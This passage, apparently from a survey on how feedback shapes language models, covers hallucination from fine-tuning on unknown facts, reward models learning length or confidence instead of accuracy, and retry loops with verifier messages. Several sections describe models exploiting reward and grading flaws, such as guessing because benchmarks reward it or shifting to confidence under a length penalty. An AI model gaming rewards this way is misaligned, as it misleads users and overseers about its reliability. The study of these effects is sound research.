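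A critique can identify the rule that the solver broke, such as the borrowing rule in subtraction, and that rule applies to more situations than the one corrected action. But the critiques also gave the solver more text to learn from at each mistake, and the experiment did not control for that.

Training three solvers to imitate the larger model's successful runs had mixed results. In the online store, their success rates fell from between 24% and 43% to between 15% and 19%, and the trained solvers kept searching for items until they ran out of turns. The demonstrations were correct, but they showed how a stronger model succeeds and contained little about the weaker solvers' mistakes. On the customer-service tasks, the same kind of training improved all three solvers, and two of them did better with it than with critiques.

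Feedback that starts from the solver's own mistake can also fail. In a small pilot, Qiu and Agarwal fine-tuned two models on verified corrections that each continued from an error in one of the model's own attempts. The models got better at predicting such corrections, but they recovered from errors less often than models trained by standard self-distillation. When the corrections replaced the standard training, the smaller model's average accuracy on five competitions was 7.3 points lower than before fine-tuning, and the larger model's was 2.4 points lower. Before fine-tuning, the models already solved about 90% of the problems in the recovery test, which left little room for improvement there but does not explain the drop on the competitions.

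The form of a critique may matter as much as its content. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models that reason at length to critique their own solutions in the same long form, then fine-tuned each model on its own correct critiques. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score over four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7%, compared with 59.1% after fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points, and two smaller models gained half a point or less. Short critiques reportedly lowered the performance of models that reason at length. If so, a correct critique can do harm merely by teaching a model to reason too briefly.

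## Fine-tuning on true answers the model does not know

A model cannot work out an obscure musician's birthplace the way it might work out the solution to a mathematics problem it first failed. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by people or larger models, and some of those answers state true facts that the model never learned. Training on these answers may teach the model to *hallucinate*, which in this literature means giving plausible but false answers.

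### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a public lecture on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to turn those facts into answers. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training on that answer teaches it to report what it knows. But the training data might also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, which the pretraining text never mentioned. The annotator's answer, "Solo", is true, but training on it teaches the model to name a film without knowing which one is right.

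Training a model on a true answer it doesn't know means correcting ignorance as if it were a slip. A child who knows how to borrow in subtraction but wrote down the wrong digit may only need to hear that the answer is 18. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two things a model without the fact could learn from the same kind of correction. It may memorise this one answer, which has little effect, good or bad. Or it may generalise and learn to make up answers to other questions. Annotators can't prevent this by checking their facts more carefully, because the facts are already right and the annotators don't know what the model knows.

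*Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already made a similar argument about training models to imitate people. A model with less information than the person it imitates guesses what it is missing, then acts as confidently as the person who knew. If it has more information than the person, it learns to act as though it had less.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it. Another suggested that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might simply add the missing fact. To test Goldberg's argument, researchers had to find out what a model knew before fine-tuning it.

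### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now several generations old. They used short questions such as "Where was [a person] born?" and put each one to the model with ten different sets of four example questions and answers. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

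- *Highly known* (24%): the most likely answer was right with all ten sets.
- *Maybe known* (23%): it was right with some sets.
- *Weakly known* (17%): it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- *Unknown* (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share whose answers were unknown to the model. The test questions were about other people and places, so memorising the training answers could not help. With half the training answers unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% when training stopped at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised every training answer, test accuracy was 38.8%.

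Training on one group at a time shows more clearly where the loss came from.

| Training questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, stopped early | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
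| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

A model that trained for 50 passes on unknown facts alone got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered such questions reliably before fine-tuning. Every training answer was true, so correct feedback made the model worse.

Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point it had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown questions from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 passes, removing them clearly helped. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern as

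accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown questions that the model has learned to answer. Learning unknown answers to another tenth of the training set therefore costs about 0.8 points. The effect was weaker but still present for types of question absent from training, so learning where places are could damage answers about who founded a company.

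The experiment supports only part of Schulman's argument. The model answered every question, so its accuracy shows how many facts it lost but not whether it became more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. Measuring this requires a test in which the model can decline to answer.

### How labels for unfamiliar questions shape later guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They proposed that a model that cannot learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still reduce its training error by learning which answers are common for those questions. It would then give those common answers whenever a question is unfamiliar.

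To check this, they trained the model on multiple-choice questions. The labels were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its answers approached an even split between B and C.

Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions with three kinds of labels. When every label was the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When unfamiliar questions were labeled "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to questions at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. A developer who adds expressions of uncertainty without checking what the model knows can therefore expect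 it to decline some questions it could answer and still make up answers to some it can't.

These results fit Schulman's argument better than a loss of accuracy does. But they only compare three fine-tuned models with each other, so they don't show that training on true answers made the model guess more than it did before.

Rewards had a similar effect. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. Guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the trained model guessed. When abstaining scored 0 instead, an answer with probability *p* of being right had an expected score of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3, so answering was better than abstaining only if *p* was above 0.6. With this reward, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

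Gaps in the overseer's knowledge also matter. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to score the facts in longer responses. One, trained on GPT-3.5's writing, greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. Another, trained on Llama 2's own writing, where unfamiliar claims are mostly false, did not. Solvers trained with the second reward model wrote biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for solvers trained with the first. For film and book plots, the figures were 80% and 54%.

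### One wrong answer with two possible causes

The open model Mistral-7B correctly answered "Indian Ocean" when asked which ocean the Java Trench is in, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt was worded differently (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*). Mistral had learned the fact and failed to retrieve it, but a model that had never learned where the trench is could give the same wrong answer. An overseer who sees only "Pacific Ocean" cannot tell which kind of model gave it, and the same correction affects the two differently.

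| Correction | If the fact is missing | If the model failed to retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| "The Indian Ocean" | Adds one fact slowly and may encourage guessing | Reinforces an answer the model can already give |
| "I don't know" | Teaches the model to admit ignorance | Teaches the model to withhold what it knows |
| Practice in retrieval | Does not help, as there is nothing to retrieve | Makes the right answer more reliable |

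Retrieval practice here means training a model on questions it answers correctly only some of the time. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on these "maybe-known" questions correctly answered 69.9% of the maybe-known test questions, compared with 60.1% for one trained on highly known questions. The test questions covered different facts, so the model had become better at using facts it already had. The training labels were true answers, as were the labels that did harm when the facts were unknown. Whether a true answer helps the model retrieve facts or teaches it to guess depends on what the model knew before training.

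Gekhman and colleagues also tried "I don't know" as the label for unknown questions, which made up half of one training set. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell from 43% to about 36%, so the model must have declined to answer some questions it would otherwise have got right. That could still be better for a user who can look things up. After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy on the questions the model answered was unchanged, so these labels also prevented most of the damage from long training.

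### Telling ignorance from failed retrieval

Simhi and colleagues separated the two causes by asking each question six times with an ordinary prompt. They classed a fact as missing if all six answers were wrong and as known if all six were right. They then asked about the known facts again with prompts that might lead the model to answer wrongly, including an instruction to be factual, a story about two students taking a hard test, and a series of false answers to other questions. The three models they tested got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong, depending on the prompt and the dataset.

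Adding an instruction to be factual and precise, whatever problems the text contained, fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts but at most 3.2% of those on missing facts. A missing fact has to come from outside the model, for instance from an agent's search tool.

The selection method explains part of this difference. The model had answered all the known questions correctly with another prompt, so many changes of wording might have restored the right answer. One of the prompts that caused the errors was an instruction to be factual, which suggests that the wording of the repair is not especially effective. The difference is still usable as a test, because if the model answers correctly after the overseer rephrases the question without giving anything away, it probably already knew the fact.

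The causes of a wrong answer are harder to separate without asking the model again. A simple classifier used the models' internal activations to sort answers into correct, wrong despite knowledge, and wrong from ignorance. Its accuracy was 60% to 70% when the prompt contained false answers and about 50% otherwise, compared with 33% for guessing. The errors also differed between models. Among facts that two models both knew, both models missed only 10% to 36% of the questions that at least one of them missed, so corrections that fit one model may not fit another.

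Simhi and colleagues left out questions that a model answers correctly only sometimes. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, retrieval practice helped most on these questions.

In the strongest recent models, failed retrieval seems to cause more factual errors than missing knowledge does. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found that the best models had stored more than 95% of the facts in its benchmark. Recall failed mostly on rare facts and on questions that reverse a fact's usual direction, and it improved when models reasoned before answering. An overseer who assumes that such a model's factual errors all come from ignorance will often choose the wrong correction. But these models will still lack facts from private records and recent events.

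### Forgetting through interference

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the loss of known facts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the fine-tuning data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at 96%.

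Kaplan and colleagues also tested why this happens. If training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge, the names in those facts should not matter. The researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries, giving some places names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 points with the identifiers.

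They attribute this to interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so training that pushes "Bergadena" toward Greece also pushes Milan a little toward Greece. With 10,000 new facts, partly realistic names caused intermediate losses, as this explanation predicts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts.

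This is strong evidence against Schulman's explanation for the loss of known facts. It is weaker evidence against his main claim, since Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions that the model could answer before training. They did not test whether it had become more likely to invent answers to questions it could not answer before. A model might also learn to guess about things with ordinary names and treat random identifiers as a separate case.

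If interference is the cause, developers don't have to choose between teaching new facts and keeping old ones. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. They call this self-distillation too, although the earlier copy is given no hint. The model learned almost as many new facts, and the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. Updating only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

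### Long answers from newer models

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect using long answers that people write for chatbots. They split each answer into separate claims and, before fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, asked it five questions about each claim, each question twice. A claim counted as known if the model got at least two of the questions right and contradicted the claim on no more than two. The researchers then rewrote the answers to contain only known claims, equal numbers of known and unknown claims, or only unknown claims. After fine-tuning, they asked the model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

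| Claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half known | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| All unknown | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained on known claims learned to refuse often. This is closer to what Schulman predicted, because the other two models wrote about people they knew little about. The result doesn't follow Gekhman and colleagues' linear trend, however, because going from half known to all unknown claims made almost no difference. The answers with only unknown claims were also shorter, which may have affected the comparison.

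The improvement in accuracy had drawbacks. Judging from the figures, the model trained on known claims made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 for the half-known model, but it also made 1,600 fewer supported claims. A similar model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing that didn't depend on knowing any facts.

Becker and colleagues also tried an older method that replaces the human answers with the model's own, which should keep training within what the model knows. It did not improve accuracy, probably because the model's answers contained false claims.

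### When grading rewards guessing

Models make up facts even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen one often enough cannot infer it. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

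"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that later training doesn't remove false answers because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews are graded this way. A developer who removes from the fine-tuning data every fact the model doesn't know could therefore still end up with a model that guesses, if they choose the version with the highest test scores.

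This explains why models guess even when they could express doubt, which Schulman's argument does not. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. But grading doesn't explain why a model would forget facts it used to know, since forgetting a fact lowers its score.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. They did not train a model this way, but Kang and colleagues taught a model to abstain using their second reward, which follows the same formula with a threshold of 0.6.

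Right-or-wrong rewards do not always make a model guess more. Becker and colleagues asked three versions of the open model OLMo 3 for the same 500 biographies. The version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 9 times. The model refused 200 times after training on preferences between answers, and 229 times after further reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 31% to 46% and then to 52%.

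## Preference labels that are right but leave out the reason

Fine-tuning on written answers can teach a model to go beyond what it knows, partly because someone else supplies the whole answer. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), annotators usually choose the better of two answers that a model wrote, which is quicker than writing one but conveys much less. *Let Me Teach You* (2023), an opinion paper that applies research on teaching to language models, points out that ranking one answer above another reveals little about how good either is and nothing about how to improve them.

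### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks when the Titanic sank. Answer A is "The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, after hitting an iceberg on its maiden voyage from Southampton to New York." Answer B is "I think it was 1913." The annotator rightly prefers A.

Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They usually assume that scores and choices are related by the Bradley-Terry model:

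P(annotator prefers A) = exp(*r*ᴀ) / (exp(*r*ᴀ) + exp(*r*ʙ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 62%. The loss is the negative log of that probability, 0.47, and training minimises it by raising A's score and lowering B's. Once the scores are 2 points apart, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to each score doesn't change them.

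Developers then train the solver to write answers that score highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and applies the same formula to the solver's own probabilities.

### How a right label can reward length

Answer A is more accurate than B, but it is longer and more confident too. An annotator who cared only about length would also have preferred A.

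Suppose a toy reward model scores answers by adding up accuracy, length and confidence, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. Answer A exceeds answer B by one unit on each feature, and the label favors A. The model initially gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error (0.5) and the difference in that feature (1). With a step size of 1, all three weights rise to 0.5.

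The model now predicts the annotator's choice with 82% confidence. But when it compares a short, hesitant, correct answer ("I think it was 1912") with a long, confident, wrong one, the correct answer gains 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.5 each for length and confidence. Its score is 0.5 lower, so the model gives it only a 38% chance of being preferred. Real reward models don't have three separate weights, but the same ambiguity affects them.

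### Mistaken labels and misread labels

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models trained on preferences favoured longer answers regardless of quality, agreed with users too readily, or overused features such as numbered lists. Annotators may have caused this by choosing worse answers because they were long or sounded confident, in which case the labels were false and more careful annotators would help. Or they may have chosen better answers that happened to be longer, and the model learned from correct labels to favour length. More careful annotators would then give the same labels, so the model would still learn to favour length.

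Researchers can study misread labels in isolation by generating the labels from a known rule. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) did this in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* with UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers are scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. Their rule gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They trained the reward model on only the texts and the resulting labels, then tested how well it predicted the labels of new pairs.

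| Correlation between the two qualities in training | Accuracy with the same correlation in the test | Accuracy with a negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

When the two qualities almost always went together in training, the model couldn't easily learn how much each one mattered. An ordinary test would barely have shown this problem, because accuracy in the middle column hardly falls. Something else must cause part of the drop, because accuracy is 4.8 points lower in the last column even with no correlation in training. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the middle row is close to what a developer would encounter.

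Reward models can mistake an irrelevant feature for the reason behind a label, and the errors can be much worse when that feature is easy to see. Robotics researchers call this causal confusion, and Tien and colleagues described it in reward models in 2023. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on images of a simulated robot handling one of two cubes. The label always favoured the larger cube, which in some tasks was always red. On a task that involved pulling the cube, the reward model ranked every new pair correctly when the cubes had their original colours, but only 5% of pairs after the researchers swapped the colours. It had learned to reward the colour, although every label was correct.

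### A length penalty on a current reward model

Developers who know that a reward model favours longer answers can penalise length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer.

The penalty shortened the solver's answers as intended, but the solver also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty diverted training toward another feature that the reward model favoured. Ordinary training on the same reward model, without the penalty, left the solver's confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

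Part of the change may have a simpler cause, since phrases such as "I think" add tokens and a length penalty favors dropping them. In either case, a developer who measured only length would have concluded that the repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

### When more comparisons help

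A single comparison is ambiguous, but irrelevant differences may average out over thousands of varied ones. In the toy example, this can happen quickly. If an annotator correctly prefers the short answer "1912" to the long answer "1913", the weight on accuracy rises to 1.12, and the weights on length and confidence fall to −0.12.

That works because the second pair separates accuracy from length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which enough data will identify what annotators value. Every combination of the relevant features must occur in the data, and no hidden trait of the annotators can influence both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. Separating two features takes far more data when they are strongly correlated and is impossible when they are perfectly correlated.

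The second condition often fails when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which people had judged answers to one group of prompts for helpfulness and answers to another for harmlessness. They included the aim behind each label in the reward models' input, but when each aim appeared with only one type of prompt, the models' accuracy was below 55% on the other combinations. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed aims and prompt types.

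Moya and colleagues make a stronger claim, that unlimited data of the same kind can leave weight on irrelevant features. They approximate DPO early in training, when the model's preferences are still weak, and find that the change in the weights, *θ*, settles where

Σ*θ* = (2/*β*)*μ*.

Here *μ* is the average difference in each feature between preferred and rejected answers, and Σ contains the average products of those differences. *β* controls how far the model may move from where it started. Length can gain weight because preferred answers are longer on average, or because differences in length go along with differences in quality. The number of comparisons does not appear in the equation, so more of the same data makes the estimate more precise but does not change the weights it converges to.

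The result has exceptions because these two effects can cancel out. If annotators' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with quality as the only input, and the model could measure quality directly, enough data would bring the weight on length to zero. Averaging over more data doesn't remove that weight when length helps predict the label beyond what the model's estimate of quality can predict. For example, if a reward model can't distinguish a correct answer of 1912 from an incorrect answer of 1913, or the reverse, length will still help it predict the label however many comparisons it is trained on.

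In one of Moya and colleagues' experiments, a small neural network learned from artificial preferences. When the researchers reversed the correlation between quality and the irrelevant features, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the network's accuracy stayed the same as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

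The source of the answers matters as well as their number. Some developers save on annotation by taking every preferred answer from a stronger model and every rejected one from a weaker model. Any consistent stylistic difference between the two models then predicts the label, whatever the prompt. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that models are more likely to learn irrelevant features from a few such pairings than from a large and varied pool. This partly supports the objection, but the pool has to vary in the features that a model could confuse.

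### Ways to record the reason

Annotators could instead record why they preferred an answer. For the Titanic question, they could do so in several ways.

| Record | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error type | "B has a factual error" | Which claim is wrong |
| Marked span | "1913" highlighted in B | What is wrong with it |
| Written reason | "A gives the right year" | How training should use the sentence |
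| Edit | "I think it was 1912" | Any error the editor missed |
| Scoring rubric | Points for the right year, none for length | Anything the rubric omits |

An edit fits most easily into existing training, because the original and edited answers form a new pair. "I think it was 1912" differs from "I think it was 1913" only in accuracy, so in the toy model only the weight on accuracy would rise. A rubric, which lists the qualities that make an answer good, can also be used to create extra training pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this so that the reward model depends on those qualities and not on length or formatting.

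More detailed feedback doesn't always help a model. In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) had annotators correct about 2,400 answers to questions that require several facts, such as whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. Annotators also chose one or more error types for each answer, such as a factual error or a missing fact, and described what was wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model, on all three kinds of feedback.

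| Training | General questions | Sports questions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, error types and descriptions | 61.6% | 75.5% |
| Without error types | 61.6% | 76.5% |
| Without descriptions | 61.1% | 79.5% |

Leaving out the error types or the descriptions did no clear harm. The four-point gain on sports questions is about eight questions out of 200, so it's weak evidence that descriptions made the model worse. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the corrections were probably more valuable. A correction already contains the missing fact, so a description adds little. Similarly, explaining an error in tutoring added little when pupils also saw the correct method.

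The errors also came from two older models, GPT-J and Flan-T5, so Llama 2 was learning from diagnoses of other models' mistakes, which may not have matched its own. Because the researchers always kept the corrections, the experiment doesn't show what reasons would add to preference labels alone.

Joshi and colleagues did find that fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at judging whether an answer contained an error from 21.8% to 89.5%. Most of this gain came from reporting errors more often. The model flagged every faulty answer but recognised only 29% of the sound ones, and always replying "error" would have scored 85.7%.

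### Preferences with and without reasons

Hwang and colleagues tested what a reason adds to a preference. In their cube experiments, each comparison could come with the reason "the cube is larger". One method trained the reward model to predict preferences and also to score the preferred video higher on the stated reason. Their own method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to split the model's representation of each video into a part related to the reason and a remainder. It requires the first part to explain the preference and, in the version shown here, the remainder to contribute equally to both videos' scores.

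The table gives the average accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours. Some models received the objects' positions and properties as data, and others received images.

| Setting | No reasons | Reason as an extra task | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, two tasks | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Data, four tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Images, two tasks | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Images, four tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

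Adding the reason as an extra task made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy when the models received data, but it helped when they received images. ReCouPLe did best in every setting, though its advantage was small with data from four tasks. So the same true reason can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how training connects it to the preference.

Reasons also made additional comparisons more useful. As the researchers increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task, the models trained without reasons improved only slightly, while ReCouPLe reached 91% on the task of picking up the larger cube. With 1,000 comparisons, it scored 82% on that task, and 78% when only a quarter of them came with a reason. Annotators might therefore not need to explain every choice.

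These conditions were favourable because a program wrote the reasons, the reasons were always right, and in the cube experiments one reason explained every preference. A person comparing two long answers may have several reasons for preferring one, or may give a reason that didn't determine the choice.

### Separating facts from style

Even a very simple reason can make a large difference for language models. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, first trained Llama 3.1 on texts about facts that change over time, then used DPO to help it recall them. In every pair, a reference answer was marked as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. But 85% of the rejected answers were factually right and differed from the reference only in wording or length.

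Ordinary DPO lowered the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%. Whether the labels were correct is debatable. The reference answer may have been better written, but training on a strict preference penalizes a small difference in style as if it were a factual error, and makes the whole rejected answer less likely, including its facts.

Yamamoto and Kawahara then had another model record whether the rejected answer in each pair was factually wrong. If it was, they kept the usual label. Otherwise, they reversed the label and gave the pair a weight of 0.17. Out of 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model toward the reference style with a weight of 1, and 852 push it away with a weight of 0.17. These effects roughly cancel, leaving mainly the factual differences. Accuracy rose to 98.2%.

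The result went in the same direction for two other models. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the model that sorted the pairs also graded the final answers. In a separate test on reading comprehension, correcting only for length gave about a third of the full method's improvement, so length was only part of the problem.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to name the irrelevant features. They add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways, and randomly label one answer in each pair as preferred. The average loss over both possible labels is 0.69 when the two answers get the same score and 1.13 when their scores differ by 2. Training therefore pushes the model to score both answers the same, which means giving less weight to whatever distinguishes them.

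The researchers tested this by training a small Llama model to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as building age and lobby size, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held and 64% of the time when it was reversed. After the researchers added ties between hotels that differed strongly in the irrelevant details, the model scored 92% and 87%. Adding the same number of ties with smaller differences in those details gave 77% on the reversed test, so the improvement did not come only from having more data.

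In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose the ties on which an already trained model most strongly preferred one of the two equal answers. A strong preference on a tie shows that the model is using a feature it shouldn't. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a reversed hotel test was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, annotators preferred the safe answers, and the researchers had usually added more emojis to those answers. Selecting ties raised accuracy on the reversed test from 59.3% to 68.4%.

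The researchers could build these ties because they knew which features were irrelevant. With ordinary answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good, and a judge impressed by confident writing may rate a confident wrong answer as equal to a hesitant right one. Training on that tie would teach the model to ignore the factual error. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one of the researchers accepted that ties can reduce a model's reliance on superficial appeal only as far as the most careful available judge can disregard it.

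## Error messages from verifiers and tools

A preference label records which answer was better but not why. A verifier that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives the solver equally little to work with, but many verifiers also return a message. A proof checker may report the line where a proof broke down, and a web service may report that a login has expired. The solver uses the message in a loop:

1. The solver proposes a program, a proof, a plan or an action.
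2. The verifier checks the proposal and ends the loop if it passes.
3. Otherwise the verifier's message goes into the solver's prompt, usually next to the failed proposal, and the solver tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts and not from the error messages. If a solver has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 15, that is 54%. A fair test therefore compares retries that use the error messages with the same number of fresh attempts, checked by the same verifier.

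### Early results on planning and code

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) made this comparison with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks. The model had to combine four numbers to make 24, colour a graph so that no connected points shared a colour, plan how to stack blocks (Blocksworld), and do the same with the words disguised (Mystery Blocksworld). A program that made no mistakes checked every answer, and the feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds.

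| Task | One attempt | Told "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Fresh attempts, with no message and no record of earlier failures, kept most of the gain. They also used fewer tokens, because the prompt does not grow from round to round. In three of the four tasks, 25 fresh attempts did better than every kind of feedback. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier. Valmeekam and Marquez (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had also found that detailed feedback improved GPT-4's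 plans little more than simply telling it whether a plan was correct.

This conclusion does not account for Blocksworld, where GPT-4 scored 27 points higher with a message about the first impossible action than with only "wrong", and 19 points higher than with 15 fresh attempts. Equally detailed messages did not help in the disguised version, where they concerned things like a "succumb" action that requires "pain". GPT-4 may have been able to use a message about blocks but not the same message in meaningless words. It also solved very few of the disguised problems to begin with, so it had less ability to build on.

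*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repaired programs with an equal number of fresh ones. After a program failed its tests, a model read the error message, explained the failure and wrote a repair. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, it did 1.05 times as well as with fresh attempts alone. When it wrote two programs and repaired each failure ten times, it did 0.97 times as well.

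When human programmers explained the failures to GPT-4, instead of GPT-4 explaining them itself, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own explanations were therefore part of the problem, and it could make use of better ones.

### What the message contains

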